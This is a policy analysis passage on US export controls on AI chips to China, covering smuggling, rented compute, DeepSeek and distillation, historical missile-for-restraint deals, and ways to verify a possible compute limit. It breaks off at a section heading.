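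Nvidia long denied that its advanced chips were being diverted to China. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public admission, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone. His admission confirms that smuggling happens but does not help estimate its scale.

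The US government had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, according to 정. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and, if Congress provides the money, 65 by the end of 2027.

### Rented chips

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, starts with the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents that large American cloud providers own and subtracts what American AI developers use. It concludes that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million. The higher figure is an upper limit on what was available, and renting that much would mean that Chinese companies used far more compute than any other estimate suggests. IFP's figure of about one million for the end of 2026 is much closer to the bottom of the range.

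In August 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was mapping which Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Chips in Malaysia can train a model as well as chips in Shanghai, so for four years the controls had limited the compute Chinese companies could own much more than the compute they could use.

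The November rule on rented computing began to change that. IFP had expected rented compute to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents during 2027 if nothing changed. Within days of the rule, Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Damac, a Dubai developer, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia.

### What DeepSeek showed

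In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. It worked through problems step by step and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had come out a few months earlier. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI developers needed so many chips. Many people also took R1 as proof that the export controls had failed.

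Much of the excitement was about a cost of $5.6 million, which DeepSeek had published a month earlier for V3, the model that R1 was built on. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and had assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

This figure covered only the final training run. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and failed experiments. It also excluded the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

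DeepSeek showed that good engineering can make up for some lost hardware. Its engineers did much of the training in 8-bit numbers to save memory and time, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication between chips. But the chips were H800s, which were legal to sell to China until late 2023 and had the same processing power as the H100. DeepSeek's success is better evidence that the 2022 thresholds were badly drawn than that a ban on such chips makes no difference.

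DeepSeek next tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Only two of the notable language models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

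R1 also did not show that China had enough chips to run such models for everyone who wanted to use them. Step-by-step reasoning uses more compute for every answer, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* identified this as a continuing bottleneck for China after DeepSeek's release.

### The gap between models

Chinese models trail American ones by months, even though Chinese companies have perhaps a tenth of the world's compute. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated from a combined index of benchmarks that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Recent figures are less careful. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, put the lag at three to six months and expected it to widen to nine. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gave a figure of up to nine months. A nine-month lag would be well within the range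 Epoch AI found.

These comparisons use only released models, so they miss any that American companies have kept internal. Benchmarks also measure a model's best performance, which gives little indication of how many people a company can afford to serve.

The lag is small partly because following takes fewer resources than leading. A developer that knows a method works can skip many of the experiments that led to it. It can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error behind those answers, so the imitator needs only an account to collect them and enough chips to train on them.

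Anthropic, an American AI developer, said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models.

It is hard to say how much of the progress distillation explains. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's answers, although it acknowledged that the web pages it used contained some AI-written text. It also published a version of R1 that had learned to reason by trial and error, without worked examples to copy. But distillation makes the gap between American and Chinese models a poor measure of the chip controls' effect, because it lets a company with few chips stay close behind. It offers no obvious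 way to get ahead, since the company needs a stronger model to learn from.

In November 2026 several Chinese developers reported or expected delays. Zhipu was having trouble with GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. According to 정, Moonshot expected the loss of foreign compute to lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba forecast slower cloud growth until 2028.

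These are the clearest signs so far that a lack of chips is delaying particular models. They can't all be effects of the new rule, though, because it had been in force for barely a week and existing rentals were still in their grace period.

### Whether the controls sped up self-reliance

China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before 2022, although Nvidia and other critics argue that the controls gave it the push it needed. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan, a year later. The plan's supporting roadmap aimed to meet 70 percent of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2025. American action against two Chinese telecommunications companies, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei from 2019, then made the danger of depending on foreign suppliers obvious. Even Brookings' *Ball game's over*, which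 opposes extending the controls, begins its account with Huawei in 2019.

Chinese spending on chipmaking rose after 2022. In 2024 Beijing created a third chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. Chinese factories' spending on chipmaking equipment grew from about $28 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Much of this went to foreign machines that were still legal to buy, and some of the buying was stockpiling. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Kyle Chan told the House China committee that China was trying to localise nearly every part of its chip supply chain.

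Progress on the machines that are hardest to build is much slower. Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could produce the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI doubts that China's advanced lithography will be ready before 2030.

The ban on Nvidia chips sends customers to Huawei. Epoch AI thinks the faults these customers find in Huawei's software could start a cycle of improvement like the one that helped Nvidia. Controls on chipmaking tools have kept Huawei's output small so far, but the chip ban has given it a market that it may keep even if Washington lifts the ban.

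Nvidia and McGuire draw different conclusions from Huawei's growth. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026), which also reported that Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. Nvidia later resumed some sales. Nvidia sees a competitor growing under the protection of the controls, and a spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems "is a fact". McGuire compares Huawei with Nvidia's total output and sees it falling further behind. Both are right about the figures, but Nvidia is concerned with whether it will lose customers, while McGuire is concerned with whether China can match America's compute.

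Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, comes closest to testing the argument. It projects the ratio of US compute to the compute Chinese companies can use in 2030 under two American policies. Under the looser policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter policy, it cracks down on smuggling and rentals and withdraws the H200 licences.

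| American policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

The self-reliance argument against strict controls depends on how much American policy changes Beijing's effort to build its own chips. If Chinese chipmaking would grow quickly under strict controls and slowly otherwise, as critics claim, the United States would have a fivefold lead in compute in 2030 under either policy. Strict controls would then have gained no compute advantage, and Nvidia would have lost a great deal of revenue. If Chinese chipmaking would grow at the same speed under either policy, strict controls would leave the United States further ahead, whatever that speed was. Beijing's refusal of H200s suggests that it would now pursue self-reliance under either policy.

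### Chips, models and military use

The controls have constrained the number of chips China owns more than anything else, but the number is also low because Chinese AI companies have less money to spend than American ones. Still, they clearly wanted more chips than they had. According to Inquisitr, companies asked BIS for permission to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and it approved about 880,000. Buyers often ask for more than they need when they expect rationing, so true demand was probably lower, but it would still have been large compared with the 1.9 million H100 equivalents in China at the end of 2025.

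Since early 2026, Beijing's own choices have caused part of China's compute shortage, including much of the gap at the H200's level. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so the nearly 580,000 H200s that BIS approved would provide about two-thirds as much processing power as Huawei's output for the year. The licence records mark entries as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and Chinese officials have held back many of the chips that did leave the factory. American controls still stop China from buying Blackwell chips, HBM and the best chipmaking tools.

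The controls have had a smaller and less certain effect on Chinese models than on Chinese compute. Rented chips, distillation and a few well-supplied companies have kept the lag behind US models to months, though RAND pointed out that the chip shortage still limits the number and reach of Chinese models.

Military use is probably the least constrained of the three. The largest army contract in WireScreen's procurement records was for a cluster of about 3,800 chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought in more than 170 times that much compute by the end of 2025, even if every chip in the cluster was as fast as an H100. Cutting smuggling by 90% could still leave enough compute for every military purchase that outsiders have found.

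## Whether chips can be traded for restraint

One defence of the chip controls is that they could lead to arms control later, even though they aren't arms control now. If China wants the chips badly enough, the United States could offer to sell them in return for a limit on Chinese compute. Alternatively, it could keep withholding them and use its lead to slow down, or to write rules for AI, before China catches up. It can't do both with the same chips, because every chip it sells reduces its lead.

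### What a trade would require

A trade of chips for a compute limit depends on four conditions:

1. China still wants what the United States is withholding.
2. Beijing believes that Washington will lift the controls and not restore them.
3. Washington has not already traded the concession for something else.
4. The chips it sells do not push China over the limit.

Chinese companies want American chips, but the Chinese government would have to accept the limit, and it has shown more interest in the means of making chips. In June 2025 it insisted on regaining access to American chip-design software. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, reported that Beijing also asked for relief from the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) during that summer's trade talks. But by August, Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20, as they later did with the H200.

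Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, expects this pattern to continue. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a 2025 interview, he summed up China's approach to foreign technology as "buy it until you can make it" and put the American lead in hardware at several years. He had by then joined Anthropic, which supports the controls. If he is right, finished chips will be worth less to Beijing as Chinese chips improve. HBM and chipmaking tools should keep their value longer, but they are a bad thing to trade for a compute limit because they would help China make chips that outsiders could not easily count.

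The offer also has to be credible. The H20 reversal of 2025 showed that Washington will lift a control if it is offered enough in return, but it gave Beijing little reason to expect the next decision to last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", noting that President Trump loosened some chip controls while Congress worked on tightening them. If the AI OVERWATCH Act passes, the president will be unable to offer Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, whatever China gives in return.

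Washington has already traded away some of what it could have offered for restraint. In May and June 2025, the two governments agreed to remove restrictions they had imposed on each other since 2 April. RANE thinks the H20 approvals were probably part of the arrangement that extended the tariff truce in August. Washington later offered the H200 in return for a share of the revenue. China accepted no limit on its compute in any of these deals. It also found that it could get controls lifted by withholding magnets. If doing that for a few months is enough, Beijing has little reason to accept a lasting limit on its computing power for the same reward. Washington's main remaining offers are Blackwell chips, HBM and chipmaking tools.

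The fourth condition is awkward because Washington would be paying with the very thing it wants to limit. Suppose China agreed to a ceiling of 5 million H100 equivalents, slightly above the 4.6 million that the Institute for Progress expected its companies to have at the end of 2026. An H200 counts as one H100 equivalent on processing power, so the ceiling would leave room for:

5 million − 4.6 million = 400,000 H200s

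BIS approved nearly 580,000 H200s for China between December 2025 and May 2026. China could make room for American chips by retiring a smuggled or Chinese-made chip for each one it bought, and it would still gain better software and use less power. Washington could also offer something other than compute, such as lower tariffs, but then its leverage would not come from the chip controls.

Chatham House doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint. It argues that smuggling is outgrowing enforcement, that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, and that putting AI to use quickly may matter more than having the best model. It criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as an asset to restrict or bargain with. It recommends several layers of control, including compute thresholds for training, limits on who can query a model and at what scale,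 and checks on cloud customers. These measures would still restrict rivals, and would not by themselves give China a reason to accept a limit.

The point about algorithms is the most serious objection to a deal that trades chips for limits on compute. If Chinese developers could manage without advanced chips, Beijing would concede little to get them, and limiting compute would achieve little. Chinese developers do not seem close to that, since companies sought licences to send 3.4 million American chips to China.

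### The missile deals with China

The United States has previously traded technology for Chinese restraint on missile exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement whose members restrict exports of missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The weight reflects an estimate of the lightest warhead that a country new to nuclear weapons could build.

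In 1991 American intelligence saw launch vehicles for China's M-11 missile in Pakistan. That June the first Bush administration stopped licensing exports to China of satellites for launch on Chinese rockets and of high-speed computers, which can help with missile tests. It also barred sales of missile technology to two Chinese state companies, according to *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1996 history by the Congressional Research Service.

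Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing that November to negotiate. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), which is based partly on interviews with American officials, reports that he was about to leave without an agreement when the two sides reached one. Baker announced that China intended to follow the regime's guidelines and that Washington understood this to include the M-11. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that China "may consider observing" the guidelines.

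Washington asked for the promise in writing, received a letter from the Chinese foreign minister on 1 February 1992, and lifted the sanctions on 23 March. American companies could then apply again for licences to sell China fast computers and satellites (Morse, 1992, *US Lifts Missile Sanctions on China*, US Information Agency).

The two governments still disagreed about what China had promised. The M-11 could reportedly carry 800 kilograms about 280 kilometres, so China argued that it fell short of the range limit. American officials replied that it would fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram warhead. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) argues that China knew the American interpretation when it made the pledge. A similar gap in the chip rules later allowed Nvidia to sell China the A800.

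In September 1992 President Bush decided to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. Beijing said this broke a 1982 American promise to gradually reduce arms sales to the island. M-11 components reached Pakistan later that year, and Wolfsthal thinks China may have sent them in response.

The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on 11 Chinese state bodies in August 1993. Within a week, a senior official said Washington was ready to discuss lifting them. Two American satellite makers, Hughes and Martin Marietta, lobbied hard for an exemption, much as Nvidia has since lobbied against chip controls. In October 1994 China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of reaching the regime's limits, and Washington waived the sanctions. The Congressional Research Service interpreted the new wording as covering the M-11, but Wolfsthal pointed out that Chinese officials had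 never said so.

The 1991 and 1994 agreements were part of a longer series. Medeiros describes an earlier exchange in 1988, after China sold medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) describes a later one.

| Agreement | What Washington gave | What China promised | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1988 | Permission to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets | Unspecified "restraint" on missile sales | Chinese companies offered newer missiles to Syria, Pakistan and others |
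| November 1991 to March 1992 | An end to sanctions on computers and satellites | To follow the missile regime's guidelines | M-11 components reached Pakistan |
| October 1994 | A waiver of the 1993 sanctions | No exports of missiles above the regime's limits | Reports of more missile parts, and help with a missile factory, for Pakistan |
| November 2000 | A waiver of new sanctions, and a return to licensing satellite launches | No help with nuclear-capable missiles, and a public list of controlled exports | Better Chinese export controls, but continued American concern |

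### How well China kept its promises

Soon after the 1994 agreement, Wolfsthal concluded that China's behaviour on missiles appeared "not to have changed at all". Two years later, the Congressional Research Service was a little more positive, noting that the US government had not formally found any transfer of complete missiles above the limits since China's first promise in 1992. But most American intelligence analysts reportedly believed that more than 30 complete M-11s were stored at a Pakistani air base.

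Looking back over two decades, Medeiros found gradual improvement. By the early 2000s China's missile exports had narrowed to dual-use assistance for a few countries, though this still helped Pakistan and Iran substantially. He found that American pressure and incentives contributed significantly to the wider change in Chinese policy, but affected missile exports much less than nuclear exports. In assessing the 2000 agreement, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly judged that China was generally becoming more cooperative, although it had apparently broken two earlier promises.

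Later assessments also differ. Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* argued that China's export controls had improved enough for it to join the regime. Kan's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015) shows that Congress was still worried about Chinese technology reaching Pakistan, North Korea and Iran.

American officials made the disappointments worse by overstating what they had obtained. The 1988 promise named no missiles or countries in public, yet Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said he was "fully satisfied". Baker also oversold the 1991 promise to Congress, according to Medeiros. A compute limit can be more exact because both sides can write it as a number, but the M-11 dispute was about a number too. Negotiators would need to agree in advance how to count rented chips, old chips and chips designed to fall just under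 a threshold.

### How a compute deal would differ

The missile deals restricted what China sold abroad, while a compute limit would restrict what it could build at home. China could go on improving its own missiles, so the Congressional Research Service judged that it had "very little to lose". Beijing would presumably want much more in return for holding back its own AI industry.

China was also under more pressure in 1991. It was isolated after the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and feared losing its normal trading status with the United States. The 1991 Gulf War had drawn attention to the dangers of selling weapons technology. Computers and satellites were therefore only part of what China stood to gain from an agreement. Today China can bargain with rare earths, and its leaders want to replace American technology.

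The missile sanctions also came with a clear way to lift them. American law tied them to particular transfers and let the president waive them if doing so was "essential" to national security. The chip rules include no such condition tied to Chinese behaviour. If Congress wanted to use chips as leverage, it could add one to a bill such as the AI OVERWATCH Act, for example by allowing sales once China had accepted a verified limit.

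Wolfsthal thought a lasting missile agreement would need restraint from both sides. He proposed that the United States limit sales of advanced aircraft in the region while China limited missile exports, and he suspected that the American limits would be harder to secure. The same could be true of compute. Beijing is unlikely to accept a ceiling in return for chips if American companies can still build as much as they like.

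Even a mutual ceiling would be difficult to set now, because the two countries' holdings are so unequal. A freeze at present levels would keep China permanently in second place, which Beijing has long refused to accept in nuclear talks. Japan accepted an unequal ratio of battleships in 1922 but renounced the treaty 12 years later. A ceiling at the American level would let China keep building for years before it reached the limit. Limiting the size of each training run would treat the two countries more equally, but the United States could still carry out many more runs.

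### Using the lead to buy time

The argument about time requires a lead long enough to use. A country two years ahead could spend six months testing a dangerous model before releasing it and still be well in front. Epoch AI measured an average American lead of seven months, and six months of testing would use up nearly all of it.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, expects the controls to lengthen the US lead over China as each generation of models requires more chips. He told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in 2026 that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. He thought that if the lead reached 18 to 24 months, China could no longer make up for it by putting AI to use faster. But he wants as large a lead as possible, and a government with that aim would be reluctant to give up any of it by slowing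 down.

Others want the lead to win. Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, recalled the head of a major AI company telling him two or three years earlier that slowing China for three or four years would be enough, because by then AI would be improving itself so quickly that the race would be over. Mallaby now thinks this was too simple, because companies and governments need time to put even a very capable model to use. McGuire said the Biden administration had never relied on the theory.

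Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that democracies use the controls to stay ahead and then persuade China to "give up competing" in return for AI's benefits, as Nathan Labenz summarised it in The Cognitive Revolution's 2025 interview *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. Labenz thought this amounted to regime change. Sullivan, by then a former US national security adviser, rejected regime change as a goal and was sceptical of any grand bargain. He called competition a "chronic condition" of the relationship.

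Sullivan preferred to let both countries build up their capabilities while they talked about shared risks, an approach he called "kind of a modern version of arms control". Talks can reduce the risk of war without limiting weapons, but they count as arms control in the 1961 sense only if each side also restrains itself.

The controls may have given the American government some time to make rules for AI, but it has used much of the time since 2022 to adopt the technology faster. Near the end of Biden's term, the White House told the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and other departments in a memorandum to use AI with greater urgency. Sullivan also opened a dialogue with China on AI risk. He said in 2025 that most of Congress still lacked a sense of urgency about domestic rules and that the Trump administration did not want legislation. McGuire said in 2026 that the political system had "yet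 to really grapple with" powerful models that anyone can download and run.

Labenz raised the possibility that denying China chips could provoke it instead of buying time. Before Pearl Harbor, the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan's leaders decided they had to strike before they ran short. Sullivan saw no evidence that China was thinking this way about chips, partly because it expects to make its own. He also thought it contradictory to call the controls both useless and dangerously provocative. But both could be true at different times, if the controls hurt China for several years, giving it a reason to act, and then lose their effect as its chip industry improves.

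### Mallaby's case for a joint regime

Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but now wonders whether the United States lost a partner because of them. He told McGuire that officials that year faced the possible threats of China getting powerful AI and of terrorists and rogue states getting it. He thought officials had to choose which threat to address, because China would not help keep AI from the others if Washington treated it as the enemy. He said the United States could instead have told China that both countries would inevitably have the technology and should jointly control its spread.

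McGuire replied that joint management would have been "profoundly more risky" than a large American advantage, which officials believed they could achieve. They also doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith, given its cyber and intelligence operations against the United States. He thought Washington would have given away its technology and eventually lost.

McGuire did not rule out cooperation on narrower dangers. During the Cold War, the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on locks that prevent anyone from arming a stolen nuclear weapon, because neither government wanted a thief or a rogue officer to use one. He thought Washington and Beijing might similarly work together to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons, without the United States supplying China with chips.

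Mallaby wanted to go further, with an agreement to restrict powerful open-weight models, which users can download, modify and run without the developer's control. The United States and China would supply AI to other countries only if they accepted the same restrictions, a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). McGuire agreed that these models were dangerous, but said that the best ones came from China, so holding back Chinese AI should come first. He also pointed out that China had joined the NPT only in 1992.

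China's decision to join the treaty is evidence against Mallaby's claim that Washington had to choose between punishing China and winning its help with non-proliferation. In June 1991, the month the missile sanctions took effect, Chinese leaders said they were considering joining. The Congressional Research Service lists the sanctions among the likely reasons for China's cooperation the following year. But those sanctions concerned particular missile sales, and China had a way to get them lifted. Mallaby's objection is stronger against controls that China cannot end by changing its behaviour.

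McGuire's doubts about China's good faith fit the missile record better than the nuclear one. Medeiros found that China's cooperation depended partly on how far it accepted the principle behind a rule. China came to accept that nuclear weapons should not spread, and its nuclear exports changed the most. It never fully accepted the American view of missiles, and kept selling missile technology after promising restraint. Beijing has its own reasons to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, so an agreement on that might last without chips in return. A limit on China's own compute would be much more like the missile promises, and even harder for Beijing to accept.

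## Whether the controls help or hinder verification

Neither country would keep to a limit on compute for long without a way to tell whether the other was cheating. The export controls already supply part of what inspectors would need, including a definition of AI chips and records of who has bought them. But the controls have also given Chinese companies reasons to hide chips and to use Chinese-made ones that don't appear in American records.

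### What inspectors would have to know

If the United States and China agreed to cap the number of H100 equivalents each could own, inspectors would have to establish how many chips exist and where they are. If the agreement also limited training runs or banned certain military uses, inspectors would have to find out who was using the chips and for what.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to locate chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this at once if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. Alternatively, each chip could report its own location over the internet, though this might reveal only the general area. The chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake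 the location.

Both methods depend on following chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a log of its work and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would then rerun a sample of the logged work on computers that both governments trusted, but no such computers exist yet. Another method is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The group could then answer users' questions but not join a large training run, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

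*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight published proposals by three tasks: supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. The measures that come from export controls mostly help track new chips. Three of the eight proposals include export controls on AI chips, and two include controls on chipmaking tools. Seven include a register of chip locations, which the American rules have never required.

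| Question | Proposed measure | Closest existing export control | What the control lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many chips exist? | Tracking from the factory, factory inspections | Licences for chips, memory and tools | Chips made in China; any count of American chips that Beijing could see |
| Where are they? | A register, inspections, location signals | Sales records and approved destinations | Routine checks after delivery |
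| Who uses them? | Customer checks by cloud companies | Customer conditions for the H200; the November 2026 rental rule | Users of Chinese-owned clouds running on Chinese chips |
| What for? | Logs, sample reruns, limits on connections | The seller's confirmation that there is no military use | Any way to test the confirmation |

Measures borrowed from the export controls would work differently in an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten's model includes a presumption of denial, as the October 2022 rule does, but applies it to transfers outside the agreement. If China joined, it would be one of the countries denying chips to those outside.

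### What the controls already supply

The controls help verification most by keeping chip production concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a figure of fewer than two dozen factories worldwide for chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Inspectors could count new AI chips at a small number of factories, packaging plants and memory makers. Without the ban on selling EUV machines to China, there would probably be more places to inspect. Scher and Thiergart add that concentrating compute in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that would have to cooperate.

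They also point out that the United States might not need an international agreement if strong controls and good security preserved its lead, because it could then regulate the most advanced AI at home. Controls that make an agreement easier to verify can therefore also make Washington less interested in one.

Negotiators would also have to decide which chips an agreement covers, and Scher and Thiergart suggest defining "AI chips" much as the American rules do. Both sides could calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its specifications. But a badly chosen threshold can fail, as happened when Nvidia modified its chips to stay within the American limits.

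But a sales threshold can exclude chips that a ceiling on total compute would have to count. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power, and for most of this period it needed no licence. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia had made about a million H20s. Together they would have the processing power of 150,000 H100s.

Sales records would give inspectors a starting figure to check against. Without import records, nobody would have known that about 50,000 of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips were unaccounted for. Ansari rates customs data analysis as ready to use now, but notes that the controls provide no way to check how buyers use chips after the sale. Nvidia would keep sales records even without export controls. The controls mainly add information about the buyer's owners and customers and the chips' final destination.

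Since November 2026, sellers have also had to consider whether a foreign data centre rents large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. A compute limit would need similar information about rented chips. Ansari warns that a customer can split its work among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole. Under one proposal, each company would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would catch a customer who split its work only if the companies shared their totals.

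Washington holds all of these records, and they cover other countries' chips. They could help it check Chinese compliance, but Beijing would learn nothing from them about the much larger American stock of chips.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in mainland China.

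Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already contains secure hardware that could sign the replies. But the method does not reveal what the chip is doing, and a chip will not reply if its owner has disconnected it from the internet.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips sold abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether someone had diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. The department would choose the mechanism, and the options include location signals,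 inspections and, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), companies' statements about where their chips are.

The Act could therefore produce anything from automatic tracking to a new paperwork requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill describes inspections only as "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. Advance warning would matter even more under a treaty, because a government might help the owner.

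The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to questions about his account.

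On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. This suggests that tracking is practical when the customer cooperates, but it doesn't show that the software could resist a determined smuggler or a government.

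The Act was not yet law in early December. It belongs to the same package of chip bills as the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Tim Scott had just endorsed for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the Act became law before year's end, the Commerce Department would have until late 2027 to impose the requirement.

Even a strict version would give inspectors fairly little information about compute inside China. It would cover new exports, but Washington may soon forbid most exports of its best chips to China. It would not cover Huawei's chips or chips already smuggled in. It would be more useful for locating the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere, and for preventing the stock of smuggled chips from growing.

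### Chips that American records miss

By blocking Nvidia, the controls moved customers to Huawei, whose sales Washington can't count. Huawei needs no American licence to sell chips in China, so its output doesn't appear in American export records. That helps to explain why public estimates of its output were so far off.

Inspectors could still count Huawei's chips if Beijing agreed. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because the factories are too large and complex. Inspectors would therefore know which factories to visit, but they would depend on China for access and production records, much as Chinese inspectors would depend on the United States.

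Smuggled chips are harder to count because the people who traded them tried to leave no records. If the chips had been legal to buy, most would have gone through ordinary sales. The top of Epoch AI's range for the number of smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom. Most proposed agreements would begin with each country declaring the chips it has. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips could expose its suppliers to prosecution in the United States and lose its chance of buying more. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date.

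Satellites can find some undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the method works well for data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

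The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and none below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government hiding a data centre would make their work harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

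### Evidence of greater secrecy

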